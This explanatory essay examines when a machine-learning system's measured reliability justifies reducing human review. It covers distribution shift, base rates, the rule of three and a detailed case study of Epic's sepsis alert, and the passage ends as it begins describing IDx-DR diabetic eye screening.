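# When measured reliability justifies letting a machine-learning system act with less human review

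## Automation authority, measured reliability and distribution shift

Machine-learning systems read medical scans, rank job applicants, drive cars and write software. Before a system goes into use, its developer usually tests it on cases with known answers. The error rate on those cases is the system's measured reliability. Its automation authority, which is decided separately, is how far its output takes effect without a person approving it first. This ranges from giving advice that a doctor can ignore to taking action that nobody reviews.

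When a machine-learning system does well in tests, someone has to decide whether it may act without human review. A hospital whose new scan reader missed few cancers in testing has to decide whether a radiologist still needs to look at every scan. An employer has to decide whether a recruiter still reads the applications that a program ranked low. Road regulators are the latest to face this decision. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must now submit a safety case, a document that uses evidence to argue that their systems are safe enough.

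A good test score is not enough on its own to justify letting a machine-learning system act with less human review. An error rate that is harmless when the system gives advice can be intolerable when it acts, because fewer people can catch a mistake before it takes effect. The score also describes only the test cases, and the cases in use may differ from them, which statisticians call distribution shift. An alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed worse in hospitals outside its first tests. People still dispute how many miles of good driving are enough for robotaxis.

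### A ladder of authority

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts that Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered a basis for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. Five steps are enough for a scale that covers only human review. The example here is an invented tool that examines photographs of moles and flags the ones that look like melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

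1. Advice: the dermatologist studies every photograph and sees the tool's opinion beside it.
2. Action after approval: the tool drafts an urgent appointment or an all-clear letter, and nothing goes out until the dermatologist agrees.
3. Action reviewed afterwards: the letter goes out at once, and the dermatologist reads every decision within the week.
4. Action checked by sampling: the dermatologist reads one decision in twenty.
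5. Unreviewed action: the letter goes out, and nobody looks at the decision unless a patient complains.

Suppose the tool receives 1,000 photographs a month and gets 2% wrong. It makes twenty mistakes a month however much authority it has. If it just gives advice, a mistake does harm only when it leads the dermatologist to give up a correct opinion. If the dermatologist approves each letter the tool drafts, a mistake does harm when the dermatologist misses it. If the dermatologist reviews letters after they are sent, all twenty mistaken letters reach patients and the dermatologist can only try to undo the effects, which works for a misplaced appointment but badly for an operation or, with other systems, a car crash. Checking one letter in twenty finds about one of the mistakes. With no review, all twenty stand and nobody learns how many there were.

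If q is the system's error rate and s is the chance that a reviewer catches a given error, mistakes get through at the rate q(1 − s). *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses this expression to analyse how people check AI-written drafts. Moving up the ladder doesn't change q, but it either pushes s towards zero or means that reviewers catch errors too late.

Requiring a person's approval does not, however, ensure that s is close to one. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers managed 82.3% and 45.5%. The machine was only advising, which is the bottom step of the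 ladder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

Reviewers may also check less when they believe a system is more reliable than it is. Lijo had an AI model check briefs that another AI model had drafted from company filings. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when they gave the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none under the true rate. The effect might not be the same size in human reviewers. Still, an inflated reliability figure could plausibly do harm in this way before anyone formally reduces the review.

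Removing a reviewer who catches so few errors is justified only if the system's own error rate, q, is low enough without review. Lijo's model can be used to calculate how low. Let κ be the average time it takes to find an error that is there, R the time to repair it, and c the time somebody loses later if it escapes. A first minute of checking finds an error with probability of about q/κ and saves c − R minutes when it does, so checking is worthwhile as long as q is above κ/(c − R). With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. If an escaped error wastes ten times as much time, the threshold falls roughly tenfold, to 0.08%. Few hospitals would agree to measure the harm of a missed melanoma in minutes, but whatever the unit, the error rate that justifies unreviewed action depends on the stakes.

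*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability. An agent is software that takes actions by itself, such as browsing or running code. A developer can make a very capable agent ask its user before each step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. The paper defines five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

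### Three ways for the cases to change

The threshold calculation took q as known, but in practice somebody estimated it from particular people in a particular place and period. If x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is the correct answer, then P(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each answer given the input. Either distribution can change between testing and clinical use.

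Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between inputs and correct answers, P(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A pedestrian in the dark should still be labelled a pedestrian, but the model's error rate can rise because it learned only an approximation of the relation between image and label, and learned it from bright images. The error rate can also rise because the new cases are closer to the boundary between answers, where mistakes are most likely.

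Prevalence shift, which many papers call label shift, is a change in P(y), the share of cases that are positive, while P(x|y), how positive and negative cases each look, stays fixed. For example, patients with influenza cough the same way in winter and summer, but there are many more of them in winter. Besides the seasons, *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) lists biased selection of the development sample among the common causes. By Bayes's rule, P(y|x) = P(x|y)P(y)/P(x), so the probability of disease given the same cough changes too. A model that reports probabilities will therefore lose calibration, meaning that its probabilities will no longer match the observed frequencies. An analyst who knows the new prevalence can correct the probabilities by putting it into the same rule.

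Concept shift is harder to repair because the relation between input and correct answer changes. For example, if a medical committee lowers the threshold for high blood pressure, a reading of 135 that doctors used to call normal may now count as high. The patients and their readings are the same, but a model trained on the old records still labels 135 as normal. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks concept shift as the most severe form of distribution shift because the function the model learned is no longer correct.

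Real changes usually occur together. A clinic that opens a screening programme may see younger patients, fewer sick ones and a new guideline in the same month. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) points out that a remedy designed for only covariate shift or only concept shift cannot handle the combination. A difference that builds up gradually after release is usually called drift.

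Some kinds of shift are easier to detect than others. A computer can detect darker photographs from the photographs alone. Detecting concept shift requires comparing outputs with correct answers, which are scarce after release, a problem that *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats as fundamental. They become scarcer as the system moves up the ladder of authority. On the lower steps, a dermatologist judges every case as part of the work. With sampling, the dermatologist judges one case in twenty, and when the system acts without review, none. An institution that allows unreviewed action therefore has the least means of detecting a change in the error rate, even though it has the greatest need to.

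### What an average leaves out

A single error rate is an average over groups, so it can mislead even when nothing in the world has changed. Here are invented results for the mole tool, first in its test and then in a town with different patients.

| Patients | Photographs in test | Errors in test | Error rate | Photographs in use | Errors expected in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 900 | 18 | 2% | 400 | 8 |
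| Darker skin | 100 | 12 | 12% | 600 | 72 |
| All | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 1,000 | 80 |

The developer could truthfully advertise an error rate of 3%, but the rate was 2% for patients with lighter skin and 12% for patients with darker skin. In the second town the overall rate is 8%, although the tool's error rate for each group is unchanged. The overall rate is the average of the groups' error rates, weighted by each group's share of patients, so it changes when the shares change. A hospital that had set a limit of 5% for dropping review would have approved the tool based on the 3% average. That would have been wrong for the one patient in ten with darker skin, because the error rate for that group was above the limit.

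The test also measures the error rate less precisely for the smaller group. Twelve errors in a hundred photographs are compatible with a true error rate from roughly 6% to 20%.

Differences of this size occur in ordinary medicine. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose positive likelihood ratio (how many times more often people with the disease test positive than people without it) was 17.0 in people with lower systolic blood pressure and 3.8 in those with higher. Breaking results down by group reveals such gaps only if someone recorded the group. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that a job applicant may resemble the test population on every recorded feature but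 differ in unrecorded circumstances, and that aggregate accuracy cannot show whether the evidence applies to that applicant.

### Base rates and the meaning of a flag

The error rates so far have lumped two kinds of mistake together. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that a system flags, and specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it leaves unflagged. Neither tells a doctor what a flag means. For that one needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, and it depends on prevalence. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the formula:

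PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a tool that flags melanoma in photographs of moles has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. It is first used in a specialist clinic where 20% of the photographed moles are melanomas. Of 1,000 photographs, 200 show melanoma, and the tool flags 180 of them. It also flags 80 of the 800 harmless moles, so 180 of its 260 flags, or 69%, are right. A chain of pharmacies then offers the tool to anyone who walks in, and 2% of the moles photographed there are melanomas. Of 1,000 photographs, the tool flags 18 of the 20 melanomas and 98 of the 980 harmless moles, so 18 of its 116 flags, or about 16%, are right.

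Overall accuracy is 90% in both places, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal that a flag has gone from probably right to probably wrong. If a dermatologist looks at each flagged photograph, the false flags create some extra work, but if a flag automatically books surgery, 98 in every thousand people would be booked for an operation they do not need.

The other output moves in the opposite direction. In the specialist clinic 97.3% of unflagged moles are harmless, in the pharmacies 99.8%. So a fall in prevalence weakens the case for letting the tool act on its flags and strengthens the case for letting it send all-clear letters, and there is no reason why one system should have the same authority over both. (The two melanomas missed per thousand may still cost more than all the needless appointments; the percentages do not decide that.)

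In real tests, the share of positive results that are correct can vary even more with the infection rate. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) repeats a calculation by Germany's public health institute for a rapid coronavirus test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. When 10% of the people tested have the infection, 81.6% of positive results are correct, but when 0.05% have it, only 2.0% are. Hefter and colleagues gave 30 physicians eight such problems with all the necessary numbers, and 93% answered a coronavirus question incorrectly. A reviewer who thinks 90% sensitivity means that nine in ten flags are correct will accept most of what the pharmacies send with little scrutiny.

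Prevalence in a new setting is often unknown, but the flags carry some information about it. At 90% sensitivity and specificity the tool flags 26% of photographs in the clinic and 11.6% in the pharmacies. Turning the arithmetic round,

prevalence = (share flagged − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which for the pharmacies gives (0.116 − 0.10)/0.80, or 2%, without a single biopsy. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* describes a general method of this type, Black Box Shift Estimation, and warns that it rests on assumptions of its own.

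The most important assumption is that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes. Monaghan and colleagues treat them as stable for practical purposes. Usher-Smith and colleagues disagree, and they have the stronger argument for diseases that vary in severity. A hospital clinic sees advanced cases and plainly healthy people, who are easy to tell apart, while a general practice sees more borderline cases. In their hypothetical example, a doctor reads that a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97%, based on a study that compared hospital patients with orthopaedic patients. At the 10% prevalence in the doctor's own practice, those figures imply that 78% of positives are correct. A second study, in the general population, finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which means that only 50% of positives are correct. Correcting for the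 base rate was necessary but removed only part of the error. Pure prevalence shift, in which each kind of case looks the same as before, is therefore something of an idealisation.

### What a clean record can establish

Where a failure would be grave, the evidence is often a run of cases without any. Surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications when Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of a result known as the rule of three. It works like this. If each case fails with probability p, the chance that n independent cases all go well is (1 − p)^n. Look for the largest p at which a run that clean would still turn up one time in twenty:

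(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n cases with no failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. The approximation is good once n is above 30.

Three hundred cases without a failure thus support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1%, and nothing stronger. Claiming a rate of at most one in 10,000 takes 30,000 such cases. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Lijo applies the rule to deciding when to stop checking. With the 0.85% threshold worked out above, a worker needs 352 consecutive error-free drafts on that kind of task, all of them checked. Lijo summarizes this as "Autonomy is earned by checking". The checking takes real effort, since the evidence for removing review comes only from reviewing.

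The derivation needs independent cases, an unchanged system and an unchanged mix of cases.

The mix of cases changes almost as soon as a system is deployed. Suppose a test of 300 cases without an error included only 15 patients with darker skin. The bound is 1% for everyone but 18% for those patients, and a clinic that mostly serves such patients has learned very little from the other 285 cases. Under every kind of shift described earlier, the bound still holds for the tested population but is not guaranteed to hold for another.

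A reliability estimate based on past cases assumes that the system hasn't changed, which stops being true at the next software update. Strictly, the count of cases for the new version starts again at n = 0. Developers rarely accept this, and they have a point when an update is small, but they then need separate evidence that the old cases still count.

Test cases are often not independent, even before deployment. If the 300 cases came from ten clinics, and whatever makes the tool fail (a badly set camera, say) affects a whole clinic or none of it, the test contained only ten independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 26%. After release, the same dependence causes failures to occur together. Unlike human error, a fault in one piece of software can reach every site that runs it on the same day.

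The algebra also depends on the unstated condition that someone can recognise a failure. For example, a patient who receives a wrong all-clear letter and then moves away is counted as a case without a failure.

### Where a measured reliability applies

Regulators use two terms to describe where a measured reliability should hold. An operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and places, in which a manufacturer has designed a driving system to operate. Under the US rule in the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, a medical device's intended use depends on the objective intent of the people legally responsible for its labelling. Their statements, the device's design or the circumstances of its distribution may show that intent.

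According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft of the new UN driving rules required manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and to specify each vehicle's operating domain by geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. The EU AI Act has a broader counterpart to intended use, called "intended purpose", which *Article 3* defines to include the specific context and conditions of use that the provider sets out in instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

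A system's defined operating domain can include cases for which its developer has too little data. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. No safety claim covers a Chinese sign, because it is outside the domain. The claim nominally covers a rare European sign, but the developer may have had too few pictures of that sign for the model to learn it. Under guidance from the University of York, a vehicle should detect when its defined conditions no longer hold and then hand back control or reach a safe state, and developers who cannot demonstrate safety within those conditions may have to restrict them further.

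## A sepsis alert that performed worse in other hospitals

In 2018 Epic Systems, whose electronic medical records more than half of US hospitals use, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Doctors often cannot be sure of sepsis until after the event. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. The Epic Sepsis Model calculates a risk score every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the patient's record. If the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert appears, and a nurse or doctor decides how to respond. The model therefore only gives advice, the lowest step on the ladder of authority.

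Epic built the first version from the records of three health systems. It used penalised logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a weighted sum of the inputs and keeps the weights small to limit how closely the model fits quirks in its training data. Every hospital that used the model got the same weights. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works 'substantially worse' than claimed, researchers find* (2021) reported that hospitals often used algorithms with little regulatory review and had to validate them on their own patients. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using Epic's model when University of Michigan researchers published a large independent evaluation in June 2021.

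### What the alerts caught in Michigan

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and their colleagues analyzed the scores the model gave 27,697 patients during 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of those stays. The model's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) was 0.63, below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's information sheet, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

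The AUC measures how well a model ranks cases. Here it is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen stay with sepsis than to a randomly chosen stay without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Some news reports mistook the AUC of 0.63 for the share of patients the model classified correctly. With alerts set to appear at a score of 6, the model classified roughly 80% of stays correctly. A model that never gave an alert would have classified 93% correctly, because sepsis is uncommon.

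At that threshold, the model gave alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 843, so the alert's positive predictive value was 12% (843 of 6,971), and staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Even if the model had caught every sepsis case, its 6,128 false alerts would have kept the positive predictive value below 30%.

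Most of the 843 patients did not need the alert because doctors had already given them antibiotics promptly. The other 183 had not received prompt treatment, so there were about 38 alerts for each patient an alert might have helped.

False alerts cause problems even when a person reviews every one. Anand Habib, a San Francisco physician who wrote a commentary on the study, told MedCity News about a patient whose lung disease caused breathlessness and a fast heartbeat, which set off sepsis warnings. Habib recalled that such warnings appeared two or three times a day, and that nurses worried each time that they were failing someone. A nurse who has dismissed seven false alerts may respond more slowly to the eighth, which makes human review less likely to catch a real case.

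Epic replied that the study had skipped the analysis and tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and had chosen a threshold that flags many patients. Its spokesperson told TechTarget (*Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*) that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, and that customers could inspect the full formula. Epic also pointed to work at the University of Colorado's hospitals, where the model was more accurate than the early warning score already in use.

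The point about the threshold is weak. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* noted that a score of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts but missed more than 67% of cases, and no choice of threshold changes the AUC. The Colorado comparison is more persuasive, since a hospital has to choose between the alert and whatever it would otherwise use. The point about tuning also had some merit, as Epic's later version showed.

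### Which patients had sepsis?

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from different definitions of sepsis. When Epic developed the model, it counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), such as signs of inflammation together with a failing organ. Wong told MedCity News that Epic had in effect trained the model to find "which patients will be billed for sepsis".

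A model can pass under one definition of sepsis and fail under the other. Suppose a patient's temperature, heart rate and kidney function meet the clinical criteria at 2 a.m. A nurse becomes worried at 6, the model's score crosses the threshold at 7, and a doctor orders antibiotics at 8. The alert counts as a success, an hour early, if sepsis began when the doctor acted, but it came five hours late if sepsis began when the patient met the criteria. If no doctor had ever recognised the sepsis and the hospital had never billed for it, a model that gave no alert would be correct under the billing definition, but under the clinical definition it would have missed the kind of patient it was supposed to find.

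Some of the model's inputs made this worse. The first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. A later Michigan study of the same version measured how much the model depended on such clues. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only those from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) concluded that the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that the input data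 encoded clinicians' suspicions. An alert that mostly repeats what the doctor already thinks is of little use as a warning, even if it ranks patients well over the whole stay.

Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong given its billing definition of sepsis. But the clinical definition is the better test of an early warning, because the billing definition leaves out the patients doctors overlook.

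There are several sets of clinical criteria for sepsis, and the model's measured performance depends on which one is used. Dutta and colleagues scored a newer version of Epic's model on the same 198,494 hospital visits under three definitions. Under Sepsis-3, which researchers commonly use, there were 5,832 cases and the AUC was 0.89. Under the CDC's surveillance definition, there were 3,881 cases and the AUC was 0.85. Under the definition based on Medicare's quality measure, there were 2,366 cases and the AUC was 0.94, the highest of the three. Yet a larger share of alerts was correct under Sepsis-3 than under the Medicare definition, because more than twice as many patients were classed as septic. A hospital therefore has to decide which of these patients it wants to find before it can judge whether the model is good enough.

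### The same model in different hospitals

Even with the definition settled, one hospital's result may not apply to the next. Researchers from Michigan, Oregon and Washington University tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

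For *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the separate results from the researchers who ran the study. In the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, the AUC was 0.54 and 0.56, barely better than chance. In the two with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%, it was 0.72. Hospitals with rates in between fit the pattern less closely. One with a rate of 8.2% had an AUC of 0.70, while another with a rate of 6.5% had an AUC of 0.60.

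The hospitals' patients must have differed in more than how often they had sepsis, because the AUC compares stays with sepsis against stays without it and doesn't depend on how common sepsis is. In a hospital full of very ill people, many patients without sepsis also have a fast pulse and failing organs, which makes them harder for the model to distinguish from patients with sepsis. A hospital's sepsis rate probably reflects how sick its other patients are.

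The mix of patients can also change within a single hospital. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, 24 US hospitals cancelled elective surgery and cut patient numbers by 35%, but daily sepsis alerts rose by 43%, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled. Some of the increase was appropriate because the remaining patients were sicker, but Singh thought that distribution shift might also have made the model less accurate.

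Patel and colleagues pooled the independent tests of the first version, from three studies and 11 sites, and got an AUC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). The whole interval is below Epic's range. But the average poorly predicts performance at any one hospital, because chance explains very little of the variation between sites. The review covered 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, and not all of the tools lost accuracy outside Epic's tests. A model that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate scored 0.79, against 0.80 in Epic's own data, while one that predicts death fell from 0.89 to 0.76. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said that most of the studies had tested first-generation models.

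Sepsis Watch, a model that Duke University trained on 2014 and 2015 records from its own university hospital in North Carolina, kept its accuracy at community hospitals in another state. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on past records from four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 over 205,005 visits in 2020 and 2021, a period that included the pandemic.

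Comparing Sepsis Watch with Epic's model is not quite fair, because Sepsis Watch was tested on an easier task. The Ohio test covered only the first 36 hours of care for people who came through an emergency department. Emergency patients range from barely ill to dying, which makes the septic ones easier to identify. In Dutta and colleagues' data, the AUC of Epic's newer model fell from 0.90 in emergency departments to 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Duke's researchers also defined sepsis by clinical signs and test orders instead of billing data. The Ohio result shows that a sepsis model can work in other hospitals, but it doesn't show which of these differences made that possible.

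Training a model on clinical labels does not ensure that it will perform as well in other hospitals. Lichtner (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, took a model trained on US intensive care patients with a clinical definition of sepsis and applied it to 40,132 admissions in Berlin. The model's AUC dropped from 0.84 to 0.67.

### Epic's revised model

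Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed several of these criticisms. Epic trained it on Sepsis-3 criteria instead of billing codes and replaced the weighted sum with an ensemble of decision trees. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using the second version as of August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the first.

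Wong and colleagues evaluated the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, each of which had retrained it locally. The old version ran in the background so they could compare the two on the same patients. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. They then found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

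| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | AUC | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The four systems still differed after local retraining. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many more of its sepsis patients. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was three times as common. These figures also exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count, because Epic considers their scores unreliable. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

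The new version is clearly better, but its alerts are still only reliable enough to advise clinicians. If a hospital used them to order antibiotics automatically at these thresholds, three to seven patients without sepsis would receive the drugs for every patient with it.

The AUC also depends on whether researchers judge each hospital stay or each prediction. Most studies, including those in the table, judge each stay once, by whether the score ever crossed the threshold before sepsis began, but staff receive the alerts one at a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version both ways on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, which had not retrained it. Judged once per stay, it had an AUC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for every true one. When each prediction was judged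 by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

One reason for the gap is that patients without sepsis typically left within five hours, while those with sepsis stayed about a week. Short stays give a model few chances to raise a false alarm. Counting once per stay also leaves out false alerts that came days before a patient's sepsis.

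Many hospitals mute further alerts for some hours after one appears, and Wong and colleagues recommend such strategies to reduce the alert burden. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53. An early false alert can mute a later correct one. The loss may be smaller with a locally trained model, but a hospital that plans to mute alerts should test the model with muting on.

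### Running the model in silence

A hospital can find out most of this before any alert reaches a nurse by running a silent trial, in which the model scores real patients as they arrive but nobody treating them sees the scores. Dutta and colleagues ran one between March and August 2024 at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts.

1. Connect the model to the live records. The team matched each input to its local equivalent, since hospitals record the same measurement in different ways, and retrained the model on about 250,000 earlier visits.
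2. Freeze it. The version and settings stayed the same throughout, so that all the results describe one system.
3. Store the scores out of sight. The model produced a new score for every adult in hospital every 15 minutes, and the software saved it without showing it to clinicians.
4. Work out who had sepsis, and when. The team applied its three definitions by computer and checked the results against a random sample of 35 patient records.
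5. Compare the scores with the outcomes, using only scores from before the onset of sepsis. The team repeated the comparison using only scores from before doctors had ordered tests or treatment, to see whether the model was just following them.
6. Choose a threshold, or decide against using the model. For each possible threshold the team calculated how many cases the model would catch, how many patients staff would have to examine and how much warning they would get.

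At a threshold of 9, the model would have caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, with a median of 3.4 hours' warning. It would also have flagged 21% of all visits, and staff would have had to assess almost nine patients to find each case. The model's accuracy mostly didn't depend on doctors already suspecting sepsis. Its AUC held up when the team used only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures and antibiotics, but fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactic acid test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The team found no drift from week to week.

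A test on old records can produce many of the same numbers as a silent trial. But a silent trial also checks that the live connection works, since archived data may be more complete than what the model receives in real time. It uses current patients and shows how much work the alerts would create before staff have to respond to them. Duke's researchers recommended a silent trial in Ohio despite the model's excellent results there. In their preprint, Valan, Prakash and colleagues' *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, they advised setting the threshold only after a trial in which front-line clinicians help judge whether the flagged patients are worth reviewing.

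The silent trial does not test how staff will respond to the alerts, because nurses never see them. Once the alerts are visible, nurses may ignore them, trust them too much or give antibiotics to patients who do not need them. The system could therefore be accurate in the trial and still not benefit patients.

A silent trial also cannot show how treatment will change the outcome that the model predicts. Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients flagged during the silent trial go on to develop sepsis. The hospital then switches the alerts on, and doctors treat five of those patients early enough to prevent organ failure. Those five never meet the criteria for sepsis, so the records show 15 correct alerts instead of 20, and the model appears less accurate because its alerts led to effective treatment. Alerts can also make the model appear more accurate than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts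 as septic only if a clinician has ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organ trouble has another cause, the patient can be recorded as septic, and the alert as correct, partly because of the alert itself.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this second effect may have inflated their results, since the alerts were live at all four health systems. They were somewhat reassured that sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. The best time for a silent trial is therefore before the first alert goes live, when the model has not yet influenced outcomes.

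To learn whether the alerts help, a hospital has to compare patients' outcomes with and without them. Very few hospitals have published such a comparison for Epic's model. Dutta and colleagues found one study that suggested better outcomes. After a hospital introduced alerts based on the model's first version, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44%. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and the alerts may have led staff to diagnose more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts prevented no deaths.

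## Eye-disease screening that gives a result without a doctor

IDx-DR, a program that screens people with diabetes for eye disease, gives a diagnostic result without a clinician also interpreting the image, whereas Epic's sepsis alert leaves every decision to a nurse or doctor. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised this use in April 2018. It was the first such authorisation for an AI system in any field of medicine. IDx-DR's developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, has renamed the program LumineticsCore.

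Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is the main cause of blindness in working-age Americans. Patients often notice nothing in the early stages, when treatment works best, so US guidelines recommend an eye examination every year. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* cites research in which only 50–60% of Medicare patients with diabetes had the yearly examination, and puts the figure at 30–40% in smaller health systems and poor urban populations. A camera in a family doctor's office could reach people who never visit an eye clinic, but a person or a computer program has to read the photographs.

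With IDx-DR, a clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks whether they are sharp and well lit and show the right part of the retina. If they don't pass, the staff member is prompted to retake them, and if the photographs stay poor, the patient gets no result. A second algorithm has separate detectors for the usual signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. It combines their outputs into a single result for the patient: more than mild retinopathy detected, or not detected.

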